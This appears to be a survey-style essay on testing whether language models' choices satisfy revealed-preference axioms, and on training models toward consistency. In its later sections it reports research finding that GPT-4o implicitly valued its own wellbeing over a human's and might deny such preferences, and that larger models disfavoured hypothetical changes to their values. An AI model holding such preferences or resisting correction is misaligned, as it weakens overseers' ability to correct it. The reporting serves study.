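Some economists and philosophers doubt that consistency is a property of choices at all. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea "essentially confused" and argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) recounts Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The extra apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom and most other consistency conditions. Yet the guest has the same goals both times, to eat fruit and to be polite.

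In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays home after learning that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. The person learns something about the host from the new option, so accepting tea is no longer the same choice.

The argument also applies to high scores. The chooser that buys whatever comes first in the prompt always scores 1 if we record its purchases as "first item" and "second item". If we swap the order of the fruit in some prompts and record the same choices as apples and pears, the score can fall to 0.50. We prefer the second record because we think a sensible chooser should care about fruit and not word order, and that belief doesn't come from the data.

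Bossert and Suzumura accept the point and try to repair the theory. In their version, the researcher lists the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and the chosen option only has to be at least as good as the others the norm allows. If manners forbid taking the last apple, a guest who takes nothing hasn't revealed a preference for nothing over the apple. Bossert and Suzumura prove that choices fit a preference of this kind if and only if they satisfy a modified axiom.

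The repair works only if researchers fix the norm before they see the model's choices. The framework allows any norm that leaves at least one option open on each menu, so a researcher who saw the choices first could forbid every option the model did not choose and thereby explain any behaviour.

A similar dispute in AI safety is about whether advanced AI systems must have goals. One argument starts from the fact that an agent with incoherent preferences can be made to lose money for certain, as in the money pump. According to this argument, a highly capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would act as if maximising expected utility. It would then pursue some goal single-mindedly, which would be dangerous if the goal were slightly wrong.

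Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) rejects the last step, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns a utility of 1 to the action the agent would take in each possible situation and 0 to every other action. The agent maximises this function whatever it does. Shah gives examples of agents that don't seem to be trying to achieve anything: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a list of actions drawn at random.

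Shah's construction doesn't make every dataset pass GARP, because Shah's utility depends on the whole history, including the occasion of each choice, while a budget test allows utility to depend only on the quantities bought. The chooser in the running example, with its CCEI of 0.80, maximises a Shah-style utility that assigns 1 to buying (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and 1 to buying (40, 20) at prices (2, 1). The chooser fails GARP only because economists assume that a bundle is worth the same on both occasions.

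This assumption is reasonable for apples, and it lets the test rule out some behaviour, which a bare appeal to "some utility function" does not. But it doesn't close the gap Shah points to. The first-listed rule resembles the agent that likes the letter A, and it passes GARP with an ordinary utility function as long as the order of the goods stays the same. Shah makes an exception for an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, because such a function would have to be fairly simple, and simple ones seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Finding one would require looking inside the model.

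Mindermann and Armstrong raise a related difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't determine what it wants by watching its behaviour, and, as their title says, a preference for simple explanations isn't enough either. A model that always buys apples may want only apples, or it may want both fruits but never read past the first line of the prompt. Inferring the goal from the purchases assumes that the model is good at pursuing it, which is part of what the score was supposed to establish.

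Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, whose title states the thesis. By "goal-directed", Grace means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training is one plausible source of such a force. If developers reward an agent for results, an agent whose choices go in circles gets less reward, so training tends to reduce this behaviour.

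A high score seems to be some evidence that a model has goals, since an agent with stable goals would usually get one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often agents without goals score equally well. On the standard two-good task, this seems to happen quite often, since many rigid rules score 1.

### Predicting choices nobody has seen

A better test is whether the fitted utility predicts new choices. Shah's utility function fails this test completely, because it can assign a 1 to an action only once the action is known. The swapper and the matcher would choose differently at prices of (1, 3).

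Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran this kind of test on 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. To average out any preference for a position, they asked every question in both orders. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ_x with variance σ_x², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

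Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of one half and a large gap into near certainty.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the formula has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. If it can predict the answers on pairs left out of the fitting, the answers must have a good deal of structure. Mazeika and colleagues found that it could, and that its accuracy rose with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were a coin toss.

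Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of the same utilities elsewhere. In the larger models, a linear formula applied to internal activations predicted preferences nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of transfer between formats, which was not found in the experiment on prices and gambles. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

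In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of preferences. The held-out pairs in the earlier experiment were new combinations of outcomes that had already appeared in other pairs. Ajayi and colleagues wanted to know whether the values extend to slightly different outcomes.

For each statement taken from the earlier dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, forming a ladder with seven rungs. The original statement in one ladder is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. GPT-5.5 then checked that the rungs were in a clear order, and 100 ladders were kept.

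Each rung was compared with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to some statement B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so the share of answers that favour the rung should never fall from one rung to the next one up. Ajayi and colleagues call a ladder's results against one statement strictly monotone if this share never falls across the seven rungs.

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. But only 59.5% of the comparisons with outside statements were strictly monotone, meaning that the model became more likely to choose the ladder's statement at every step up. In one example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary by the same research group, the outside statement is that one alligator is saved from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness over the alligator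 at two points where the happiness got stronger.

| Strictly monotone results | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but size didn't help reliably. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%. These results count against the claim that coherence grows with scale. However, Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

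One changed answer out of 20 on a single rung can make a model fail a ladder. An unfinished version of GLM-4.5, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, scored only 10.1%, yet its results followed a rising curve more closely than the average model's did. The researchers scored that version from its exact probabilities instead of counting answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so its curve had to rise at every step to pass, while a model that gave the same answer 20 times on several rungs in a row could pass with a flat curve. MINT Lab's summary treats the low score as strong support for the view that such unfinished models are mixtures of many characters, which seems to overstate what the score shows.

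A high score can also mean little because flat results can earn one. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human would be, is strictly monotone. That choice may be reasonable when the human would get only ten minutes of happiness, but a model that ignored the rungs would also get 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average results were notably flat. A model can therefore pass the ladder test by following a rigid rule, which is also a weakness of GARP.

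A prediction test by Ajayi and colleagues supports the other side. They fitted a formula to 80% of the combinations and tested it on the rest. The formula predicts the odds of choosing a rung from its height and the statement it is compared with. Given one answer that chose the rung and one that didn't, it assigned a higher probability of choosing the rung to the first 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the rungs' heights, this figure fell to 66.4%.

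The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A simple utility function predicts these models' answers far better than chance, even for slightly altered outcomes, but the answers also contain frequent small reversals that no exact utility function could produce. This looks like a strong tendency with a lot of local error. Ajayi and colleagues prefer to call it a regularity inherited from training data, and predictive success alone can't show whether it is that or a value system. Both papers also rely mostly on hypothetical questions with one-letter answers. The evidence for coherent goals would be much stronger if the same utilities predicted what a model does when it has work to do and money to spend.

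### A coherent goal can be a bad one

Andrews points out that if a model passed every test of this kind, its behaviour would follow from well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but that "both could be terrible".

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted the utility of N lives with the curve a ln(N) + b. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A similar calculation implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

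The ratio of ten may reflect a weak response to the number of lives as much as a lower value placed on American lives. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. When a model hardly responds to the number of lives, a is small, so even a slight preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. Either would still be a concern in a system that had to allocate medicine.

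Coherence could also make a bad goal harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how desirable a future would be if a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures as less desirable when the reversal was more severe. The futures were hypothetical, and the researchers don't report any model acting to prevent such a change.

No budget index measures which goals a chooser has. In the task of dividing money with a stranger, a chooser that keeps every dollar and one that gives every dollar away both have a perfect CCEI of 1.

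## What can a low score mean?

If a set of choices has a CCEI below 1, no single monotone utility function fits all the choices as recorded. The score alone does not show why. The model may have one stable goal but misread the prices or make random slips. It may have two goals and alternate between them. Or the experiment may contain an error, such as a program that recorded the wrong number. The cause matters because clearer wording could fix a misreading but would not help if the model's goals change from one prompt to the next.

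### Misread prices

A chooser whose goal never changes can still score low if it misreads prices. Suppose it has 100 points to spend on apples and pears and wants as much fruit as possible, of either kind. When apples cost 1 point each and pears cost 2, it should spend everything on apples. But if it reads the prices as pieces of fruit per point, it expects 200 pears, spends everything on pears and gets 50. When the prices are swapped, it makes the same mistake and buys 50 apples. Each bundle would have cost 50 points at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.50.

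A researcher who suspects this can rescore the choices at the prices the chooser seems to have read, (1, ½) and (½, 1). The points allocated to each good stay the same, so the bundles become (0, 200) and (200, 0). Each would have cost 200 on the other occasion, so there is no violation and the score is 1. Rescoring has to start from the points because the recorded quantities already reflect the true prices.

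*Price Heterogeneity* (2022) formalizes a version of this idea, in which consumers share one utility function but each faces their own real or perceived prices. The researcher needs to specify the misreading in advance and apply it to every prompt. Otherwise every dataset would count as rational, because a chooser that always believed apples and pears cost the same, and was indifferent between them, could reasonably buy any mix of the two. GPT-3.5's lower score when prices are reworded, for instance, does not fit a single, constant misreading.

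### Random error

A chooser that aims to spend half of its 100 points on each of two fruits, but sometimes misses, can score below 1. At prices (1, 2), it spends only 25 points on apples and buys (25, 37.5). At prices (2, 1), it spends 75 points on apples and buys (37.5, 25). Each bundle would have cost 87.5 points at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.875.

Errors this large are rare if they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. As before, a violation on these two budgets takes fewer than 33⅓ points on apples at least once at (1, 2), and more than 66⅔ at least once at (2, 1). Each purchase has a 4.8% chance of missing by that much in the relevant direction. But the chance of a violation grows quickly with the length of the experiment:

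| Purchases at each set of prices | Chance of violating GARP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 20% |
| 50 | 83% |

The goal and the size of the errors are the same in every row, so failing a long test is weak evidence against a stable goal.

In 1985 Varian proposed a way to test whether errors of a plausible size could explain a failure. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a later version that treats each observed purchase as the true purchase plus an error, finds the closest set of purchases that satisfies GARP, and measures the distance.

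The running example shows how such a test works if the errors are in how the chooser allocates points. The chooser put 20, 80 and 50 points on apples at prices (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest change that restores consistency is to raise the 20 to just over 33⅓ or lower the 80 to just under 66⅔. Either change is about 13⅓ points, or 178 when squared. If the chooser's intentions satisfied GARP, its squared errors must have added up to at least 178. For three independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the sum of squares exceeds 7.81σ² only 5% of the time. So if σ is below about 4.8 points, the researcher can reject the hypothesis of a stable utility function at the 5% level. If σ is larger, random error remains a possible explanation.

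The difficulty is knowing σ. With a language model, the researcher can estimate it by presenting the same budget many times, each time in a new conversation. At temperature 0 the replies would hardly vary, but the model could still make different errors at different prices, so it would be better to vary something irrelevant, such as the order of sentences in the prompt.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, do not need to know the distribution of the errors. They assume only that some known average of the errors is zero, for example that people's perceived prices are right on average. They applied their test to the people in Ahn and co-authors' experiment, most of whom had failed GARP. They could not reject the hypothesis that these people were maximising stable utility functions when they allowed for misperceived prices, but they strongly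 rejected it when they allowed only for slips in carrying out a choice, such as clicking in slightly the wrong place. They conclude that misperceived prices were probably the main source of error, which is plausible because the subjects had to read the prices off a three-dimensional graph.

This test gives one result for a whole group and needs many choosers, though a researcher could use many runs of a model instead. It also allows for a lot of misperception. The test statistic was 17.9, and rejection would have required about 180, so the test might miss a good deal of real inconsistency. It also does not cover the chooser that reads prices upside down, because that chooser reads a pear's price of 2 as ½ every time and its errors do not average out.

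To check that slips average out, Aguiar and Kashaev used data from another experiment, in which people had to click on a given target on the budget line. Their misses averaged close to zero. A similar exercise would be useful for language models, because if a model fails to buy 30 apples when told to, its low score may have nothing to do with what it prefers.

A statistical test can also reject the hypothesis of a stable goal because of departures too small to matter. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) argues that researchers should instead ask whether the departures are economically significant, which the CCEI is meant to measure.

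### Two goals in alternation

Suppose a model shops for an apple-pie baker in half its prompts and for a pear-jam maker in the other half. It buys as many apples as it can for the baker and as many pears as it can for the jam maker, and makes each of these purchases three times:

| Prices | For the baker | For the jam maker |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (100, 0) | (0, 50) |
| (2, 1) | (50, 0) | (0, 100) |

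Each customer's purchases have a CCEI of 1 when scored separately, but the pooled purchases have a CCEI of 0.50 because the jam maker's purchases of (0, 50) contradict the baker's purchases of (50, 0). The pooled HMI is 0.75, since dropping the three purchases of (0, 50) leaves nine consistent ones out of 12. A chooser with one goal who made three mistakes in 12 purchases could get the same HMI, so the score is some evidence of a second goal but not proof.

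A more direct approach is to look for the smallest number of utility functions that together explain every choice. In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) found that four or five were enough for 500 observations of households buying different kinds of milk. A single utility function could explain at most two thirds of the observations, according to Liang (2016) in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*. Trying every possible grouping would take far too long, so Crawford and Pendakur wrote an algorithm that puts upper and lower bounds on the smallest number.

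In the baker example, the smallest number of consistent groups is two, but GARP does not determine which purchases belong together. One customer could have made all nine purchases that remain after dropping (0, 50), if that customer likes 50 apples and 100 pears equally. WARP does not allow such ties, and the true division is the only one that gives two groups consistent with WARP. *What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) shows that finding the smallest number of groups without WARP violations is a graph-colouring problem. Each purchase is a point, two points are linked if their purchases together violate WARP, and linked points must have different colours. The smallest number of colours needed is the number of groups.

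With enough groups, any set of choices becomes consistent, and each random error may look like a separate preference. Liang therefore proposes penalizing each extra preference, so that one is added only if it explains enough additional choices. In Liang's example, diners prefer dishes that are hard to prepare when frog legs are on the menu, because frog legs suggest a skilled chef, and easy dishes otherwise. They also make random errors. With ten dishes, one ranking explains 47% of their choices and two explain 93%. A third adds only about 3 percentage points, and explaining every choice takes six. The sharp drop in improvement after the second ranking suggests two real preferences plus some noise.

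Someone who used only the best single ranking would conclude that the diners were irrational 53% of the time and would mispredict most of their future choices. New data would distinguish the two explanations, because frog legs will change the diners' choices again the next time they are on the menu, whereas a random slip probably won't recur on the same dish.

A researcher who doesn't know which goal was active in which prompt can still get some evidence from the frequencies of the answers. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether a set of frequencies could have come from a mixture of consistent choosers. With the budgets at (1, 2) and (2, 1), a consistent chooser may spend less than a third of its money on apples at (1, 2), or more than two thirds at (2, 1), but not both. So in any mixture of consistent choosers, the share of answers at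 (1, 2) that do the first and the share at (2, 1) that do the second add up to at most 100%.

| Chooser | Under a third on apples at (1, 2) | Over two thirds on apples at (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prices upside down | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Alternates between baker and jam maker | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Picks every split with equal probability | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Aims for half and half, with random error | 5% | 5% | 10% |

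Only the chooser that misreads prices fails this test. The random chooser passes because its answers could also have come from a crowd of people with fixed but very different tastes. So the test can detect a systematic mistake, but passing it does not show that a model has goals. The test also assumes that the mixture of goals stays the same at all prices. If the model shopped for the jam maker only when pears were expensive and for the baker only when apples were expensive, its sum would also be 200%.

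### Stable goals that break the rules

Some choosers violate GARP because their preferences do not meet its assumptions, one of which is that the chooser always wants more of something. Suppose a chooser's ideal bundle is 20 apples and 20 pears, and it likes other bundles less the further they are from that. The ideal bundle costs 60 at prices (1, 2) or (2, 1), but the chooser must spend all 100 points. The closest it can get is (28, 36) at prices (1, 2) and (36, 28) at prices (2, 1). Each of these bundles would have cost 92 at the other prices, so the chooser's CCEI is 0.92. If it could leave points unspent, it would buy (20, 20) both times and, with the amount spent treated as its budget, score 1. Wang and colleagues rejected any reply whose points did not add up to 100 and kept asking until they had 25 valid answers, so a model in their experiment could not reveal a preference for spending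 less.

A short list of options can also create violations. Suppose a chooser can use each apple only with a pear, so its utility is the smaller of the two quantities. It has 100 points to split between them in steps of 10, which gives 11 options. At prices (1, 2), its best options are (30, 35) and (40, 30), which both make 30 pairs, and it takes (30, 35). At prices (2, 1), it takes (35, 30), which ties with (30, 40). Each chosen bundle would have cost 95 points at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.95. GARP assumes the 5 points left over could have bought something better, but neither list had a better option. If the steps were 5 points, it would choose (35, 32.5) and (32.5, 35), and the violation would disappear.

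The assumption Harbaugh and colleagues made for their short menus rules out this chooser. Chen and colleagues cite their work, and a 2013 discussion by Polisson and Quah, in connection with the listed options they gave GPT-3.5.

Other choosers may be unable to compare some bundles. Suppose a chooser rejects a bundle only if it could have had more of both fruits. Every bundle on a budget line meets that standard, so the chooser could buy (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1), as in the running example. Its CCEI would be 0.80 even though both choices meet its own standard. Economists call such preferences incomplete, and a utility function cannot represent them because it ranks every pair of bundles.

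Weak preferences can also lower a score. Harbaugh and colleagues let their subjects revise their choices. Among seven-year-olds, those who made more changes ended up with fewer violations, given how many they had started with. Among 11-year-olds and undergraduates, making more changes did not reduce violations. The researchers interpret this to mean that the older subjects who changed their choices had only weak preferences between the options.

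### Recording errors

One misread reply can give a consistent model a low CCEI. Suppose a model has 100 points to spend in each of 25 tasks, at different prices, and always buys only the cheaper good. In one task, apples cost 1 and pears cost 10, so the model spends all its points on apples. The program that reads the reply swaps the two numbers and records 10 pears. In another task, apples cost 2 and pears cost 3, and the program correctly records 50 apples. Those apples would have cost only 50 points in the first task, and the 10 pears would have cost only 30 in the second, so the two recorded choices are inconsistent. This error lowers the CCEI from 1 to 0.50 or less. The HMI falls only to 0.96, because the other 24 choices are consistent.

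Recording errors can also affect the results of human experiments. Harbaugh and colleagues report that in an experiment with hospital patients who earned and spent tokens, between 5% and 50% of the patients violated the axioms, depending on how the researchers allowed for these errors.

Wang and colleagues made parsing easier by requiring replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Checking the format and the total catches refusals and bad arithmetic but misses swapped numbers, which still add up to 100. It also misses answers that the model itself attached to the wrong task, as the small models may have done.

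### Telling the causes apart

The cheapest check is to find the purchases in the worst violation cycle and read the original replies. This would be the obvious place to start with the very low scores reported for o1-mini's expert roles. If the replies match the record, the researcher needs new prompts. This table lists what each cause should lead to in a simple case:

| Cause | Same budget, asked again | Choice between a bundle and one with less of both goods | What should raise the score |
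|---|---|---|---|
| Steady misreading of prices | Much the same answer | Larger bundle | Clearer wording, or rescoring at the misread prices |
| Random error | Answers scattered around one point | Usually the larger | Averaging repeated answers |
| Alternating goals | Two or more clusters | Larger bundle | Scoring each goal's choices separately |
| Satiation | Much the same answer | Sometimes the smaller | Letting the model leave points unspent |
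| Short list of options | The same answer, or one that ties with it | Larger bundle | A finer list |
| Incomplete preferences | Answers spread along the budget line | Larger bundle | None of these changes |
| Recording error | Reply and record disagree | Reply and record may disagree | Correcting the record |

The choice between a larger and a smaller bundle should state quantities and omit prices, so that a model that misreads prices can still choose correctly. This test is also the best way to distinguish incomplete preferences from random choice. Both can produce answers all along the budget line, but a random chooser would take the smaller bundle half the time.

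Averaging repeated answers without first checking their spread can be misleading. The model that shops for the baker and the jam maker buys an average of (50, 25) at prices (1, 2) and (25, 50) at prices (2, 1). These averages satisfy GARP and look like the choices of a shopper who wants some of each fruit, although the model never bought both fruits together.

Comprehension questions are most useful when they use the task's wording and ask which good is cheaper, because a model can multiply points by returns correctly and still treat a high return as a high price. It also helps to swap the names of the goods but not the numbers. If the model's choices reflect a preference for apples, its points should move with the word "apples". If the points stay where they were, the model is probably responding to the numbers or the order, and recording its choices as apples and pears may be misleading.

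When a researcher finds a misreading that raises the score, the next step is to test it on new prompts, because one of several possible misreadings may fit the original 25 choices by luck. A real misreading should also predict how the model allocates its points at new prices, and it should disappear when the prompt states how many apples and pears each allocation would buy.

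## Can models be trained to score higher, and what would that achieve?

Training could probably raise a language model's score on budget tasks, but no published experiment appears to have trained a model on its CCEI. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposed doing so in February 2026 and revised the proposal in August, but neither version includes an experiment.

### A penalty without an answer key

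A program generates budget tasks, the model answers them, and the program calculates a penalty, 1 − CCEI, from the answers. The developer then adjusts the model's weights in training to reduce this penalty and meet other targets. Nobody has to label correct answers, which don't exist for a choice between apples and pears. The chooser in the running example gets a penalty of 0.20, which the program can calculate without knowing what the chooser should have bought.

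The proposal relies on the "if and only if" in Afriat's theorem. A penalty on contradictions between pairs of purchases could fall to zero while the model still chose in a cycle, as in the example with plums. GARP rules out such cycles too, and a utility maximiser that always wants more never violates it. Andrews points out that if a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices could reject them as irrational. The developer does not have to specify the utility function.

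Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index because the CCEI is continuous. Suppose a chooser buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2), and training gradually changes what it buys at prices (2, 1):

| Bought at prices (2, 1) | 1 − CCEI | MPI |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 20) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (34, 32) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| (33⅓, 33⅓) | 0 | 0.10 |
| (33, 34) | 0 | 0 |

The first penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the contradiction disappears. The MPI is still 0.10 at the last inconsistent bundle and then drops to 0, so a small change in the model's choice can cause a large change in the penalty. But because the first penalty is continuous, it can be zero even when the choices are inconsistent, as the third row shows. The February version overlooked this problem. The August version draws prices at random, which rules out such ties.

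Another weakness of the CCEI as a training signal is that it depends only on the worst cycle. If training repaired nine of ten equally bad contradictions, the penalty would not change. A developer could instead use the minimum cost index, which would fall with each repair, or calculate the CCEI on many small batches and average the results.

Andrews suggests describing the same budget in several ways and counting how often the model's choices contradict each other across descriptions. This would target the problem GPT-3.5 had with price framing, which a test with one wording can miss. A second model could also search for budgets on which the first model's choices tend to contradict each other.

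Standard training from human feedback already relies on a kind of consistent ranking. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to give each reply a score, and the language model learns to produce replies that score highly. This assumes that preferences can be represented by scores, which cannot form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this assumption as strictly stronger than GARP. But the assumption applies to the reward model, and the language model trained on its scores can still make inconsistent choices when it divides a budget. The survey found no study that had run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that relax the assumption.

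The closest evidence that a consistency penalty would work comes from experiments on probability judgements. A model that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Andrews proposes a penalty for such contradictions too, and cites several experiments in which training made probability judgements more coherent. In one, by Chandak and co-authors (2025), rewarding accurate forecasts reduced contradictions even though the training did not target consistency. But learning to be accurate removes contradictions because forecasts have correct answers, which preferences over fruit lack.

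### Extending the penalty to uncertain events

A model could have consistent preferences and consistent probabilities and still fail to combine them. For this case, Andrews uses the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility (SARSEU), which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015.

Suppose an apple pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, a pear pays $1 if it doesn't, and nobody tells the chooser how likely rain is. A subjective expected-utility maximiser has one belief about the chance of rain and one utility function for money, and buys the bundle with the highest average utility, weighted by that belief.

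The axiom applies to any list of payoff pairs in which the first payoff of each pair is larger than the second, and each event and each purchase appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second. For any such list, the price of the first payoff divided by the price of the second, multiplied across all pairs, must be at most 1.

The chooser that buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (33, 34) at prices (2, 1) satisfies GARP and has a CCEI of 1. We can pair its 33 apples with its 20 apples, and its 40 pears with its 34 pears, so that each event and each purchase appears once among the larger quantities and once among the smaller. In both pairs the larger quantity cost 2 per unit and the smaller cost 1, so the product of the price ratios is 2 × 2 = 4 and the axiom fails.

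To see why no belief about the rain could excuse these purchases, let μ(s) be the chooser's probability for event s, u′ the marginal utility of money, and λ_t the marginal utility of income in purchase t. If utility is smooth and the chooser buys some of each asset,

μ(s) u′(x_t(s)) = λ_t p_t(s).

If we substitute this into the price ratios and multiply them, every μ and every λ cancels, because each event and each purchase appears equally often in the numerator and denominator. This leaves u′(33)/u′(20) × u′(40)/u′(34). With diminishing returns, neither ratio can be above 1, so the product cannot be 4.

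Echenique and Saito also proved the converse: choices that satisfy the axiom always fit some belief and some concave utility function. This gives Andrews the same kind of guarantee as Afriat's theorem. To measure failures, Andrews counts a pair only if the larger payoff multiplied by e still exceeds the smaller one. The index E is the largest e at which no violation remains, and the penalty is 1 − E. In the example, 34 pears are 85% of 40, so E is 0.85 and the penalty is 0.15.

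Andrews's February version scaled the price ratios instead. That index would stay at 0.5 while the second bundle moved along its budget line from (33, 34) towards (30, 40), then jump to 1. The revised index rises smoothly, so it rewards gradual improvement.

Training on this axiom would also discourage ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to have that preference, and that tests exist for weaker standards that allow it. Choosing an axiom therefore partly means choosing how the model should behave. Andrews knew of no revealed-preference test of whether a language model maximizes expected utility with subjective beliefs.

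### Training on consistent shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP in training differently, by generating consistent choices for a model to learn from. Their model, Amazon's Chronos-2, has about 120 million parameters and forecasts series of numbers; it is not a language model. The experiment tested how well it could predict people's purchases, not whether it had coherent preferences of its own.

The training data came from 50,000 synthetic consumers, each with 50 budgets of 100 to spend on three goods. For each budget, a program did the following:

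1. Draw a random split of the money between the goods, with every split equally likely.
2. Convert the split into a bundle at that budget's prices.
3. Keep the bundle if it satisfies GARP together with the consumer's earlier purchases, and otherwise draw again.

After the purchase of (20, 40) in the running example, about two thirds of the budget line at prices (2, 1) satisfies GARP, so the program would accept about two draws in three. By Afriat's theorem, every consistent history belongs to a possible utility maximiser, so the program can generate a wide variety of tastes without writing down a utility function. (As published, the algorithm keeps the last draw when it reaches its maximum number of attempts, so some histories could contain violations.)

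Aguiar and Kashaev then adjusted a small part of Chronos-2 on these histories and tested it on the 154 people in Ahn and co-authors' experiment, most of whom violated GARP. They gave it each person's first 35 purchases and the prices that came next. The table shows the average straight-line distance between the predicted and actual bundles:

| Purchases predicted | Random bundles | Chronos-2 before training | Chronos-2 after training | Reduction in error |
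|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

With ten purchases to predict, the trained model did better for 121 people and worse for 33. People with a higher CCEI were easier to predict (correlation 0.46), but Aguiar and Kashaev advise against using the index to decide whose purchases the model should predict.

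The improvement is large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the consistency of the training data. A comparison with a model trained on 50,000 random choosers would help, but Aguiar and Kashaev don't report one. Even a random chooser tends to buy less of a good when its price rises, because the same money buys less of it. Chronos-2 could have learned this pattern from inconsistent data, along with the fact that spending always adds up to 100.

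Aguiar and Kashaev raise three objections to Andrews's penalty. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give it. They also cite Nitsch and colleagues' evidence that the CCEI is an unreliable measure of individuals. The first two objections apply to most penalties in machine learning, and only experiments can show how serious they are here. The third seems weaker for models than for people, since a developer can average the score over thousands of budgets.

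Chen and colleagues found no correlation between customers' consistency in an experiment and their consistency in a supermarket, which is more worrying for the proposal. If models are similar, penalizing inconsistent choices in grocery-budget tasks might not make their investment decisions any more consistent. Andrews recommends varying the context of the tasks, which would help, but the developer can't include every kind of decision the model will face.

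### Changing what a model prefers

Other researchers have changed models' economic choices directly. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to make models match the risk attitudes of the personas they were playing. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. For a persona that liked risk, the preferred reply might describe gambling as thrilling, and the other might favour safe options.

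The researchers tested the models by asking them to choose between gambles and sure amounts. From the answers they estimated a value function from prospect theory, a standard model of how people judge gains and losses:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The first draft, by Liu, Yang and Tam, gives average estimates for Llama 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (7B). They imply that a $100 loss had these weights relative to a $100 gain:

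| Persona | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk with gains and losses | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoids risk with gains and losses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training put Llama's personas in the right order, but even the cautious persona weighted a loss little more than a third as heavily as an equal gain, whereas people usually weight losses more heavily. For OLMo, the draft reports parameter changes in the intended directions, but the changes in λ and β nearly cancel out at $100. Neither model's attitude to gains changed much. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same, so the training did no obvious damage.

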